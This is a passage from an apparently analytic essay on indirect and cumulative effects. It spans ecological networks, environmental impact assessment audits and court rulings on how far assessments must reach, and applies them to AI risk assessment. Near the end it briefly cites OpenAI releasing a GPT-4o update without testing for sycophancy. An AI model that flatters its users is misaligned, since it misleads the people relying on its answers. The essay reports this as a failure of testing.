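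*N* = *I* + *G* + *G*² + *G*³ + …

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which accounts for energy when it first arrives from outside. *G* is the direct flow, and the terms from *G*² onwards are the indirect flow.

The infinite sum *N* can be calculated without adding its terms one by one. Multiplying it by *G* gives *G* + *G*² + *G*³ + …, which is the original sum without its first term, *I*. This means *GN* = *N* − *I*, which rearranges to (*I* − *G*)*N* = *I*, so *N* = (*I* − *G*)⁻¹. This works only if the terms shrink towards zero, which they do in an ecosystem because energy leaves at every step, mostly as heat.

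For example, suppose species form a ring in which each passes a share *g* of its energy to the next, and the last passes it back to the first. If one unit of energy enters the ring, the direct flow is *g* and the indirect flow is *g*² + *g*³ + … = *g*²/(1 − *g*). The ratio of indirect to direct flow is therefore *g*/(1 − *g*).

| Share passed on (*g*) | Direct flow | Indirect flow | Indirect ÷ direct |
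|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Indirect flow therefore exceeds direct flow whenever each species in the ring passes on more than half of what it receives. The ratio of indirect to direct flow also depends on the ring structure. In a straight chain of four species with *g* = 0.8, the energy stops after three steps, so the indirect flow is 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.152 and the ratio is 1.44 instead of 4.

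### Energy flows in model ecosystems

In *Evidence for the Dominance of Indirect Effects in 50 Trophically-Based Ecosystem Networks*, Salas and Borrett (2010) applied this method to 50 models that other researchers had built of real ecosystems, mostly freshwater and marine. Indirect flows were larger than direct ones in 37 of the models. Some models described the same place in different seasons or conditions, so Salas and Borrett also counted by ecosystem and found that indirect flows were larger in 27 of 35.

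They then kept only the 35 models that allowed recycling and included microbes, and indirect flows were larger in 31 of these. This restriction is reasonable because microbes return much of the energy in dead matter to the food web, so a model without them leaves out a real process. But it also favours the hypothesis, since recycling makes indirect flows large.

The result was fairly robust to small errors. When Salas and Borrett randomly changed the flows by up to 5%, the change rarely altered whether direct or indirect effects were larger. But the true errors may be greater, because the original modellers often lacked measurements of the flows to dead matter, on which recycling depends, and calculated them by making inputs and outputs balance.

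The method also counts the same energy each time it moves. In the ring with *g* = 0.8, one unit entering from outside produces a total flow of five units. The count describes the energy's routes, not how much one population would change if another disappeared. This differs from what Menge's experiments measured, so the higher figure doesn't contradict the 40%.

Other ways of counting give much lower figures. Shevtsov (2012) found that an average of 9.2% of energy in model food webs travelled over indirect paths, and at most about 30%. *Indirect Energy Flows in Niche Model Food Webs* (Shevtsov and Rael, 2015) describes a method for this kind of model that considers only pairs of species in which one eats the other, and measures how much energy also reaches the predator by longer routes. Salas and Borrett included flows between species that never meet. The results differ partly because the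 teams defined "indirect" differently.

Dodds and Nelson (2006), in *Redefining the community*, used published estimates of how strongly species affect one another to study chains of influence in 20 groups of species. Longer chains were weaker on average. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their method, which scaled every link to a strength of at most one and then multiplied the links together. A weak average also doesn't show that the total indirect effect is small, because there can be so many chains. Seven species have at most 42 direct interactions but 13,650 possible indirect chains.

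In groups dominated by competition, those chains tended to help the species at the end when they had an even number of links, because a species benefits when another suppresses its competitor. This partly offset the harm from direct competition.

### Evolution among plants and their partners

The same matrix inverse appears in a model of evolution. In *Indirect effects drive coevolution in mutualistic networks*, Guimarães, Pires and colleagues (2017) ran 60,000 simulations of how traits would evolve, using 75 real networks of species that benefit one another, such as flowers and pollinators or fruit trees and the birds that spread their seeds.

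A flower may evolve to suit its pollinator, which is evolving to suit 20 other flowers. Those other flowers influence the first one without interacting with it. Such indirect effects matter most for specialists, species with few partners. In one simulation of a seed-dispersal network, direct partners accounted for less than 30% of the selection on specialists, and species they never interacted with accounted for about 40%. The rest came from other features of the environment.

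This example is relatively favourable to indirect effects because it covers only specialists and assumes that partners strongly influence evolution. In the whole-network averages that Guimarães and colleagues plot, indirect effects contribute at most about 40% to 50%. Ecologists observed which species interacted, but the evolution was entirely simulated.

### When direct effects are enough

Grasslands provide the clearest evidence that direct effects can outweigh indirect ones. *Direct effects dominate responses to climate perturbations in grassland plant communities* (Chu, Kleinhesselink and colleagues, 2016) used long records of individual plants from five sites in western North America to fit a model to each community, then simulated small changes in rainfall, temperature and variability. The direct effect was the change in a species when the model held its competitors constant. The indirect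 effect was the further change when the competitors could respond too.

Indirect effects were weaker than direct ones in 37 of 45 cases. A species' full response correlated closely with the direct effect (*r* = 0.94) and hardly at all with the indirect effect (*r* = 0.13). Forecasts that ignored the competitors would therefore usually have been close to right.

These results also depend on a model, though it was fitted to decades of observations. The model included only common plants, not the animals that eat them, so it could not show an effect like that of the spiders on goldenrod. It also held the strength of competition constant as the climate changed.

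The studies that compare indirect with direct effects differ in how much they observed and how much they calculated:

| Study | Observed | Inferred or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menge | Changes after experiments on 23 shores | The routes by which the changes spread | About 40% indirect |
| Chu and colleagues | Growth, survival and new plants at five sites | Responses to a changed climate | Indirect effects weaker in 37 of 45 cases |
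| Salas and Borrett | Some of the energy flows in 35 ecosystems | The remaining flows and all longer paths | Indirect flows larger in 37 of 50 models |
| Guimarães and colleagues | Which species interact in 75 networks | All of the evolution | About 40% indirect for specialists in one example, compared with under 30% direct |
| Shevtsov | None of the flows | The food webs and their flows | 9.2% indirect on average |

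Indirect effects exceed direct effects most clearly in the studies that relied most on calculation, although Shevtsov's result is an exception. In the studies that stay closest to observed populations, indirect effects make up a substantial minority of the total, or less.

### Conditions that make indirect effects grow

Some features of a system strengthen indirect effects, which helps explain the disagreement. In the energy models, the best supported of these features is recycling. Salas and Borrett found that it was strongly correlated with indirect flow, while the number of species and the density of links between them were not. In the St. Marks seagrass beds, indirect flows exceeded direct flows at two sites in a sheltered bay, where bacteria recycled more of the dead matter. The reverse was true at two sites in and near a river mouth, probably because the water carried much of that matter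 away.

In the simulations by Guimarães and colleagues, indirect effects were stronger in large networks where specialists shared partners with well-connected species, and weaker in networks divided into nearly separate groups.

A network can change quickly from many separate clusters to one large one. *Phytochemical diversity and seasonality are associated with a critical transition* (Cosmo, Maia and colleagues, 2026) recorded which caterpillars fed on which plants of a single shrub species in a Brazilian forest. In the rainy season, the plants and caterpillars formed about eight separate clusters, and 43% of the pathways between them were indirect. In the dry season, one cluster contained about 90% of the plants and caterpillars, and the indirect share rose to 74%. Both seasons' networks had 62 plants and 18 caterpillar species, but the dry season had far more caterpillars, which joined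 the clusters together. The indirect shares count possible pathways, and the study did not measure the strength of the effects along them.

Chu and colleagues found that indirect effects tended to be stronger for species that competed for the same resources, and in communities where the climate affected some species very differently from others. For example, if two plants need the same water and a drought hurts only one, the other gains from its rival's decline. It gains little if the drought hurts both equally or if the two plants don't need the same water.

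*How collectively integrated are ecological communities?* (Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these conditions in a single number, the *spectral radius*. It describes how fast the total strength of indirect paths shrinks or grows with each extra step, based on how strongly species affect one another relative to how strongly they limit themselves. The contribution of longer paths falls below 5% after about five steps when the spectral radius is 0.5, and after about 29 when it is 0.9. At 1 or more, the sum of the paths does not converge, and the long-term result can't be divided into contributions from separate paths.

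The community may still be stable when that happens, but its short-term response to a disturbance becomes a poor predictor of its long-term response. In the team's simulated communities, these predictions became steadily less accurate as the spectral radius rose. The spectral radius stayed low in hierarchies, where influence runs mostly in one direction, because they contain few feedback loops.

### What may carry over to AI

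These conditions are more useful than the percentages for thinking about AI. Recycling has a clear counterpart, because developers train models partly on text from the internet, some of which earlier models wrote. An error in one model's answers can therefore reach people who never used that model and then return in a later one. Publishers or developers who filter out most such errors would act like the river at St. Marks, which removes material before it can circulate.

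The connections within ecosystems also have a counterpart in AI. A fault in a model used in thousands of products can reach many institutions at once, and those institutions also deal with one another. The same number of faults in unrelated systems would have fewer paths connecting them.

Chu and colleagues' result suggests looking for people who compete for the same thing and whom AI affects differently. Suppose two translators serve the same clients and only one uses AI. If she doubles her output and lowers her prices, the other may lose work without using AI herself. The effect would be much smaller if they translated different languages for different clients. An assessor with good evidence that such competition and differences were absent could reasonably focus on direct effects.

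The sunfish all survived, and the large change happened one step further along the chain of effects. A trial could likewise find that a chatbot's users are doing well and miss a change in how they treat their families. Sheriff and colleagues' review supports the opposite caution, that an effect on users' intentions may fade before it reaches anyone else. Only measuring the effects on other people can show which has happened.

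The numerical ratio of indirect to direct effects in ecology can't be carried over to AI harms. Raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the ratio in the ring, so a small mistake in estimating *g* changes the result substantially, and nobody has measured the equivalent share for errors, habits or lost jobs. A false claim can also multiply as it spreads, which energy can't do. If everyone who hears the claim tells two more people, each step is larger than the last until there are too few new people to tell. Unlike grasshoppers, people can also notice a problem and change the rules. Finally, indirect effects in ecology can be good or bad for the species they reach, so even a correct ratio would not be a ratio of harms.

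The ratio also depends on how researchers group the parts of a system. Salas and Borrett point out that lumping many kinds of microbes together in a model can hide the indirect flows among them. With AI, a researcher who treats all of a chatbot's users as a single group might count bad advice that one user passes to another as part of the direct effect. A researcher who treats each user separately might count the same advice as indirect, and so report a different ratio for the same harm.

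## Audits of cumulative effects assessment in environmental review

Companies and public agencies that want to build mines, dams or roads must often study the environmental damage first. For decades, governments have also legally required many of them to consider how it would add to the damage from other projects. Researchers have audited the resulting documents to see whether the assessors did so. The audits are evidence about *W*, the weight assessors give to cumulative harm, in a field where ignoring such harm can break the law.

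### How the duty began

Environmental impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made it compulsory for federal projects (Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues, *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*). A US agency usually starts with a short study called an environmental assessment. If the agency expects significant effects, it must then write a much longer environmental impact statement. Otherwise it publishes a "finding of no significant impact" and the process ends, so an agency can avoid a lot of work by concluding that no effects are significant.

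US agencies have had to consider cumulative impacts since 1979, according to *Questionnaire checklist for cumulative impacts* (Canter and Kamath, 1995). *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) dates similar duties to 1986 in Brazil, 1988 in Mexico and 1991 in New Zealand. In 1995, Canada required project sponsors, the companies or agencies proposing the work, to consider a project's effects together with those of "other projects or activities that have been or will be carried out" (Blakley, Noble and MacLean, *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*). Canada replaced the law in 2012 and again in 2019 but kept the duty in similar words.

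### What the auditors counted

McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, checked 89 US environmental assessments from the first half of 1992 against the federal rules, thirteen years after the duty to consider cumulative impacts began. Only 35 of them (39%) mentioned cumulative impacts. In eight of those, agencies stated that there were none but gave no evidence, and in another five they identified a possible impact but called it insignificant without any analysis. Agencies therefore left the subject out or dismissed it without support in three-quarters of the assessments (67 of 89).

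The rest had gaps too. Nineteen assessments covered cumulative impacts on some resources but not others. Eighteen listed other activities that could add to the harm, but only those similar to the project, usually in the agency's own field. For example, an agency planning a road might count other roads but overlook a mine beside the same river.

Burris, Knox and colleagues (1997), in *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*, reviewed 30 US assessments of various kinds of project and found that 14 (47%) mentioned cumulative impacts. With samples this small, the difference from 39% could easily be chance. Those 14 typically discussed cumulative impacts in general terms, without clearly stating the area and period covered or the method used.

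An assessment that doesn't mention cumulative effects isn't always flawed. Some projects are too small or remote to contribute to any, and an assessor may have considered a cumulative effect and dismissed it without writing that down. The thirteen unsupported conclusions are harder to excuse, because the assessors had recognised the question and answered it without evidence.

Longer documents handled cumulative effects somewhat better. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (Cooper and Canter, 1997) reviewed 33 full impact statements and found that agencies' documentation of cumulative impacts had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent and inadequate. Agencies write these statements for the projects they expect to do the most damage, so the result is weak evidence about the far more numerous small projects.

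Assessors in the early 1990s could also blame a lack of guidance. The US government's main handbook on the subject, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), appeared five years after McCold and Holman's sample. That excuse is now weaker, but Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* that "many problems that historically plagued cumulative effects analysis persist".

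In 2001, Baxter, Ross and Spaling reviewed 12 Canadian cumulative effects assessments. They found that the methods hardly differed from those used to assess a single project's effects, and that both the analysis and the follow-up were weak. They also criticised the *scoping*, the decision about which effects, places and periods to cover. Weak follow-up limits what any audit can show, because without measurements taken years later, auditors can't tell how many findings of "insignificant" were wrong.

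Most of these audits check whether environmental reviews consider cumulative effects, not whether this influences decisions. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* comes closer to measuring influence. Of the 35 marine projects it examined, 30 had methods for assessing cumulative effects, but only six had methods for using the results in a decision. Only four covered all three of scoping, assessment and decision-making.

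None of the audits compared similar assessments made with and without a legal duty, so they can't show that the duty had no effect. Without it, for example, only 5% of the 1992 assessments might have mentioned cumulative impacts. But the audits do show that for at least its first thirteen years, the duty was not enough to make most US agencies address cumulative impacts, let alone give them proper weight.

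### Six explanations for the failure

Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, argued that Canadian practice was "doing more damage than good" because the public might wrongly believe that someone was looking after cumulative effects. They based the six problems they identified on two decades of professional experience rather than a formal review of cases, so the problems are best read as informed hypotheses.

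A project's sponsor asks how the project will affect, say, a moose population. But to find out whether the moose will survive, an assessor has to start with the moose and consider every serious pressure on them, including logging and hunting. Canadian assessors call what they track, such as a moose population or a river, a *valued component*. According to Olagunju and colleagues, Canada still assesses major oil pipelines one by one.

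Project sponsors want permission to build, and even those who care about the environment tend to do only what the regulator requires. They can also reasonably ask why they should pay to study other companies' future projects. *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2017) found that some sponsors still treated cumulative effects assessment as a legal obligation without practical merit.

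Some ecosystems change abruptly once the stress on them passes a threshold, and may not recover, as happened to the north Atlantic cod fishery. Finding that threshold takes research over larger areas and longer periods than one project can pay for. Assessors therefore tend to assume no threshold exists, or ask local people how much change they would accept, which doesn't reveal how much the fish can survive. In Blakley and Russell's review of research from 2008 to 2018, researchers were still calling for a better understanding of thresholds.

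Project sponsors usually analyse their project's own effects first and then add a short chapter on cumulative effects. Sinclair and colleagues describe the same practice eleven years later. Reformers disagree about how to fix this. Cooper and Canter wanted a separate part of each impact statement for cumulative impacts, while McCold and Holman wanted assessors to discuss them immediately after the direct impacts on each resource. A separate section helps reviewers find the cumulative analysis, but it also makes it easier for assessors to leave that work until last.

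Duinker and Greig thought that most practitioners found cumulative effects mysterious and that classifying them as additive, synergistic and so on had not helped. An animal experiences all the pressures on it at once. Confusion about what the term means was the most frequent complaint in the 171 papers Blakley and Russell reviewed. In Germany, for example, the law didn't define cumulative effects and consultants disagreed about what they were. New Zealand has had impact assessment since 1973, yet *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment* reports that its courts have added to the confusion.

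Assessors often looked only a few years ahead, considered few kinds of future activity, and tried to predict a single most likely scenario. Olagunju and colleagues report that assessments of Australian coal seam gas projects are still particularly poor at stating the period they cover, even though groundwater effects may last a very long time.

All six problems therefore seem to persist, but the later reviews are not independent of the earlier ones. Duinker co-wrote both Canadian papers and a 2013 review that Sinclair and colleagues, and Blakley and Russell, rely on. Olagunju and colleagues repeat the verdict of Sinclair and colleagues on Canadian practice almost word for word. Academic reviews may also miss successes, since Blakley and Russell point out that much good practical work appears only in government and industry reports. The American audits are more independent, and they found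 the same narrow scoping and missing analysis.

### Habitat clearing in Australia

Audits of assessment documents can't detect damage that was never assessed. Ward and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of damage in *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* by combining satellite maps of forest and woodland with the ranges of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. More than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat were cleared between 2000 and 2017. Over 93% of that area (more than 7.1 million hectares) was never referred to the federal government for assessment.

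Australian law requires a referral only if an action could have a significant impact on a protected species or community. The person who wants to clear the land makes that judgement first. The Conversation's *Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency* suggests that many people decided their own clearing was insignificant, while others didn't know about the law, ignored it, or wanted to avoid the cost of a referral. Farmers and other agricultural developers made only 1.3% of referrals, although clearing for pasture was the main cause of habitat loss.

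The 93% therefore includes both clearing that people honestly thought too small to report and clearing that broke the law, and the satellite maps can't distinguish the two. The maps also show where a species could live, which may include places where it doesn't. Better enforcement alone might not have saved much of the land, since the government allowed 99% of the actions that people did refer, sometimes with conditions. But the maps record actual losses, so they are stronger evidence of cumulative damage than any count of passages missing from assessments.

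### How a real loss becomes "insignificant"

Koalas lost about a million hectares of potential habitat in those years, or 2.3% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 43 million hectares. Clearing 100 hectares removes about 0.0002% of that, which almost any assessor would call insignificant, yet 10,000 such clearings add up to the million hectares. Each percentage is correct, but it is a mistake to use it to decide whether the loss matters.

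The comparison can also leave out past damage. Suppose a valley once had 10,000 hectares of forest and has 2,000 left, and a new quarry would destroy 20. The assessor reports a loss of 1%, which doesn't count the 8,000 hectares already gone. If fifty successive projects each took 1% of what remained, they would remove about 40% of the 2,000 hectares. The same arithmetic applies to comparing each AI model with the one before it.

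Duinker and Greig partly defend using present conditions as the baseline. They argue that a project's impact is the difference between a future with it and a future without it, and that counting past damage again cannot undo it. This is the right way to measure the project's contribution, but it doesn't show whether 1,980 hectares of forest are enough for the animals that live there.

An assessment with narrow boundaries misses other projects that contribute to the same harm. In Duinker and Greig's example, fish suffer only when more than 70% of a stream's water is taken at low flow. One project would take 40% and another 35%, so the two would harm the fish only in combination. IEMA's *Cumulative effects assessment*, from a British professional body for environmental assessors, warns that practitioners can miss such combined effects when they concentrate on effects that are significant individually.

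An assessor can make an effect seem smaller by drawing a wide boundary around the habitat, which reduces the project's share of the loss, and a narrow one around the list of other projects, which reduces the total. Each choice may look reasonable by itself, so anyone checking the assessment would have to notice that the two boundaries don't match.

The sponsor also has little control over the other projects, and often little information about them. Blakley and Russell cite research on wind farms that describes getting enough data from rival developers as "difficult if not impossible". According to Duinker and Greig, assessors for the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta could not obtain other companies' plans and did not want to invent them. Even a sponsor with perfect data would have a reason to avoid a finding of "significant", because that finding could delay or block its project over damage caused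 mostly by others.

These pressures all favor finding cumulative effects insignificant, which helps explain why assessments treated as a mere legal formality "invariably" do so, according to Sinclair and colleagues. They cite a quarry in Nova Scotia and a proposed mine in Ontario as examples. Some of those findings may still have been correct despite the poor method.

### Where assessment has worked better

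Queensland has one of the stronger systems for assessing cumulative effects, which covers the groundwater that companies remove when they extract coal seam gas. The state designates "cumulative management areas" and has a clear procedure for regularly predicting and reporting the combined impact in each one. The industry pays most of the cost. The system avoids several of the usual faults because the forecast covers a whole area's groundwater and doesn't depend on one company's guesses about its rivals. Olagunju and colleagues consider the scheme unusually detailed by Australian standards, but say it gives relatively weak protection to ecosystems that depend on groundwater. Their praise for its design isn't evidence that the groundwater is in better condition.

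Australia also strengthened its national rules in 2013, after public concern about the rapid growth of coal seam gas. Companies proposing a coal seam gas project or large coal mine must now consider its effects on water together with those of past, present and foreseeable developments. The companies still write the assessments, but an independent scientific committee reviews them and advises the minister before the minister makes a decision.

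Sponsors of neighbouring projects can also assess them together. *Assessing the Cumulative Effects of Project Clusters* (Piper, 2001) compared four British assessments from the 1990s that covered groups of wind farms and mixed industrial developments. It can be hard to call an assessment a success or a failure. Sinclair and colleagues note, for example, that other researchers found some good practice in the Cheviot mine assessment, even though its assessors lacked the plans they needed.

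A regional study can still neglect cumulative effects if nobody asks for them to be assessed. Off Newfoundland, a government committee modelled future exploratory drilling for 2020 to 2028 and mapped it alongside other activities, which a single oil company would have struggled to do. But the committee's instructions mentioned cumulative effects only briefly, according to *Regional Assessments Under the Canadian Impact Assessment Act*. The committee's analysis did not suggest that drilling would be heavily clustered, so the brief treatment may have done little harm.

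Planners in Ontario worked out a framework that linked regional and project assessments for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area, but Duinker and Greig report that nobody put it into practice. The Queensland scheme had an advantage because the law specified who would pay, who would report and how often.

### Which causes are present in AI

| Cause of neglect in environmental review | Is it present for frontier AI? |
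|---|---|
| Assessors study one project at a time. | Mostly. Companies test each new model, though Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its public models. |
| The assessor wants approval. | Yes, and the company usually makes the release decision itself. |
| Nobody knows the threshold. | Yes, and trust and independent judgement don't even have agreed units. |
| Cumulative effects get a separate, minor place. | Often. Research on slow harms may have no influence on a release. |
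| Assessors disagree about the concept. | Yes. Company frameworks and laws define the relevant harms differently. |
| Future projects are unknown. | Yes. Companies can't be sure what their rivals will release. |
| Each project adds a small share of the total. | Sometimes. One model can reach hundreds of millions of people. |
| The sponsor lacks data on other contributors. | Partly. A developer has records of its own users but not of its rivals'. |
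| Approval locks in the damage. | Partly. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded. |

The largest difference between environmental review and AI risk assessment is who controls the total harm. A mining company adds one mine to a landscape that many others have altered, while an AI developer can add up the harm among its own users without knowing its rivals' plans. Evidence from environmental review is therefore a better guide to harms that many companies and their customers cause together, such as job losses or a general decline in trust, than to harms within a single company's service.

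But OpenAI had the control and the data, and still did not test for sycophancy before releasing its GPT-4o update, so a lack of control can't explain that failure. The wish to release a product and the habit of judging replies one at a time are more plausible causes. They correspond to two of the six causes Duinker and Greig identify, the focus on approval and the separation of cumulative effects from the main analysis.

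Poor AI risk assessments are also easier to correct than poor environmental ones. A developer can correct an assessment after release, as OpenAI did, if somebody notices the harm in time. Environmental assessors rarely can. Once a company has built a dam, the valley stays flooded for decades, so nearly everything depends on the assessment beforehand. The Canadian audit also found that assessors often did little to follow up their predictions.

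AI assessment starts from a weaker position in other respects. US agencies published their environmental assessments, so McCold and Holman could count the unsupported conclusions, but AI companies keep many of their tests private. Environmental groups in Alberta successfully challenged federal decisions in court over poor treatment of cumulative effects, whereas few AI laws impose a comparable duty that outsiders can enforce.

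If a new law only told developers to "consider" cumulative harm, many would probably write short chapters calling it insignificant. The case of TikTok's rewards programme suggests that a duty can have more effect when the law requires an assessment before launch and a regulator is willing to enforce it.

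## How far an assessor has to look

Legislators who wanted a similar duty for AI would have to decide where an assessment may stop, because each consequence can lead to others. A railway can make new oil wells profitable, the wells supply refineries, and the refineries pollute the air of a town a thousand miles away. Opponents of wide review object that this chain has no natural end, so an assessor who had to follow it could never finish. If they are right, developers have a good excuse for a low *W*, the weight they give to indirect and cumulative harm. Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada have faced versions of this problem in environmental cases and set different limits.

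### A railway and the oil it would carry

A group of counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile freight railway to connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, wrote a 3,600-page impact statement and approved the line. The Board expected the railway to lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere, but it didn't fully analyse the damage from either. Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them.

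The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). One reason was that judges should defer to an agency's choices about scope and detail if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*.

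The other reason was causation. An agency may still have to consider a project's effects far away or years later, such as runoff that harms wildlife downstream, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA's Analysis* (2025) explains. But if the railway leads somebody else to drill a well, the well is a separate project, and the agency need not study the well's environmental effects even if it can foresee them.

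Three of the eight justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground. Justice Sotomayor wrote for them that the Board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of the oil it would carry, so the Board wasn't responsible for the harm from producing and refining that oil.

Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that a review should start from the proposed project, since the statute refers to it. It is more doubtful whether this means that another person's involvement breaks the causal chain. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* objects that Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, didn't consider whether it would do so in other fields, such as the law on compensation for injuries. It adds that the Board followed the same chain when it counted an oil boom among the railway's benefits. An AI developer would be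 just as inconsistent if it claimed credit for productivity gains at its customers' firms but dismissed job losses at the same firms as too remote.

### Oil that somebody will certainly burn

In the British case, a company applied to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Its environmental assessment counted the about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases that the site itself would release, but not the more than 10 million tonnes from burning the oil. It therefore left out about 99% of the emissions. The county council accepted this boundary and approved the project. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the approval in court.

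In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* that the council's approval of an oil project was unlawful, according to the official summary. Both sides agreed that somebody would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. The majority held that these emissions were effects of the project wherever they occurred. Refining the oil first didn't break the causal chain because it doesn't change what the oil is for.

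A lower court had worried that this reasoning would make assessment unworkable. The assessment of a steelworks, for example, might have to include the emissions of every car and aircraft that contained its steel. The majority replied that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate is possible. On this view, the duty does not extend to effects that an assessor could only estimate by conjecture.

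Lord Sales disagreed, arguing that national governments already deal with emissions from fuel and that a local council shouldn't take practical control of that policy. He also thought the extra burden would be disproportionate. But all five judges rejected the idea that each council could decide for itself whether such emissions count as effects of a project. The American court gave agencies much more freedom. AI companies mostly choose the scope of their own assessments, so the British approach would change their practice more than the American one would.

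Neither country's law forbids a harmful project. Surrey could have studied the emissions and then approved the wells anyway. The lack of a natural end to the inquiry is therefore less alarming, because a duty to study a distant harm is much less demanding than a duty to prevent it.

### Many permits and one treaty

The Canadian case was about cumulative harm. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, and their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, trap and fish, but it also lets the government "take up" land for purposes such as mining and lumbering. Over several decades the province authorised oil and gas wells, logging, mines, hydroelectric works and farm clearing across their territory. Blueberry argued that all of these permits together had broken the treaty, without claiming that any single permit had.

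In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the province responded that it had consulted Blueberry River First Nation and had policies for considering cumulative effects. Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the territory no longer had enough suitable land for Blueberry to exercise their rights meaningfully. She also found that the province had known of their concerns for at least a decade and still had no adequate, enforceable way to assess cumulative effects. No court had previously held that the cumulative effects of many projects could breach a treaty, according to Hamilton and Ettinger's *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (2021). Their *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (2021) reports that the court ordered the province to negotiate with Blueberry on ways to manage these effects.

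Justice Burke reached this result by asking what condition the land was in and who had authorised the development, so she did not need to decide how much harm each well or road had done. But she also had a treaty, which gave particular people a right and gave the court a standard for judging whether too much had been lost. No comparable document sets out how much entry-level work or independent judgement a society must keep.

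### Rules that changed with the government

The US rules on cumulative effects have changed repeatedly since 2020. The original 1978 rules required federal agencies to consider direct, indirect and cumulative effects. In July 2020 the first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative impact. It also said agencies should generally disregard effects that were remote in time or place, or that came at the end of a long causal chain. The Biden administration restored the older categories in April 2022.

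In February 2025 the second Trump administration removed all versions of the rules, and it made the removal final in January 2026. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives the Council's lack of authority to issue binding rules as the reason. The Council had relied on a 1977 presidential order for that authority, and President Trump revoked the order. The Council said it was not reconsidering the substance of the earlier rules, so the repeal is not evidence that assessing cumulative effects was unworkable.

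The 1969 act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they approve. But the government no longer has a binding definition of cumulative effects that covers every agency, and each agency mainly follows its own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) reports that, under non-binding guidance from September 2025, agencies need not analyse effects from projects that are separate in time or place or outside their regulatory authority.

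### Applying the tests to entry-level jobs

Judges and rule-makers have used four tests to decide where an assessor may stop: whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the cause was, whether the decision-maker had control, and whether another body was responsible. A developer about to release a model that does the work of trainee bookkeepers could use the same tests to decide whether to assess the loss of trainee jobs.

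The payroll studies make it reasonable for the developer to expect that some firms will hire fewer trainees, but how many fewer is much harder to predict. If 10,000 trainees each become twice as productive, firms will need only 5,000 of them to do the same amount of work, but if cheaper bookkeeping also doubles demand, they will need all 10,000. The model therefore resembles steel more than oil. The developer still has to look, because the Finch majority relied on certainty that both sides had agreed on and didn't make it a requirement. But an honest assessment would give a wide range for the number of trainee jobs lost.

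Whether a model is a close enough cause of job losses depends on whether an employer's decision to replace staff counts as a separate project. Under the reasoning in Seven County it probably would, and the assessment would leave out the job losses. The Finch reasoning is less favourable to a developer that advertises its model as a replacement for junior staff, because an employer who replaces them is using the product as intended. Car manufacturers can't rely on treating their customers' decisions as separate either. They must allow for failures from "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even if a contract forbids that abuse, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

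Control can mean control over one's own contribution to a harm or control over the total. The Board couldn't lawfully use the oil as a reason to refuse the railway, but an AI company controls its own contribution because it can delay a model, change its design or raise its price for almost any reason. It doesn't control the total, because employers decide whom to hire and may buy a rival's model. British Columbia did, since it had authorised the development, and a national government comes closer to that position in the labour market than any AI company does.

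Governments also have the main remedies for unemployment, including taxes, benefits and training. Lord Sales's argument therefore seems stronger for jobs than it was for oil. But a body can be responsible for a problem without assessing it in time. Kavanaugh could point to other agencies that would have to approve the drilling and refining, whereas no agency reviews a firm's decision not to hire a trainee. If developers leave job losses to governments, they should at least share the usage records governments would need to study the problem.

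The four tests give a different result for loss of users' skills. Trials have already shown an immediate loss, though not a lasting one. An assistant can cause this loss without any action by an employer or other company, and the developer can change how readily it gives complete answers. Schools have some responsibility for pupils' skills, but hardly anyone is responsible for those of adults. Under these tests, developers therefore have a much better excuse for not assessing the labour market than for not assessing their products' effects on users.

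### Narrower duties and a more resilient society

Fearnley and colleagues similarly extend safety assessment to psychological harm but not to systemic harm. Practitioners in their field, system safety, have traditionally tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. They argue that the debate over social media showed that a product can hurt its users without injuring them physically, but that systemic harm presents "intractable practical challenges" for existing methods.

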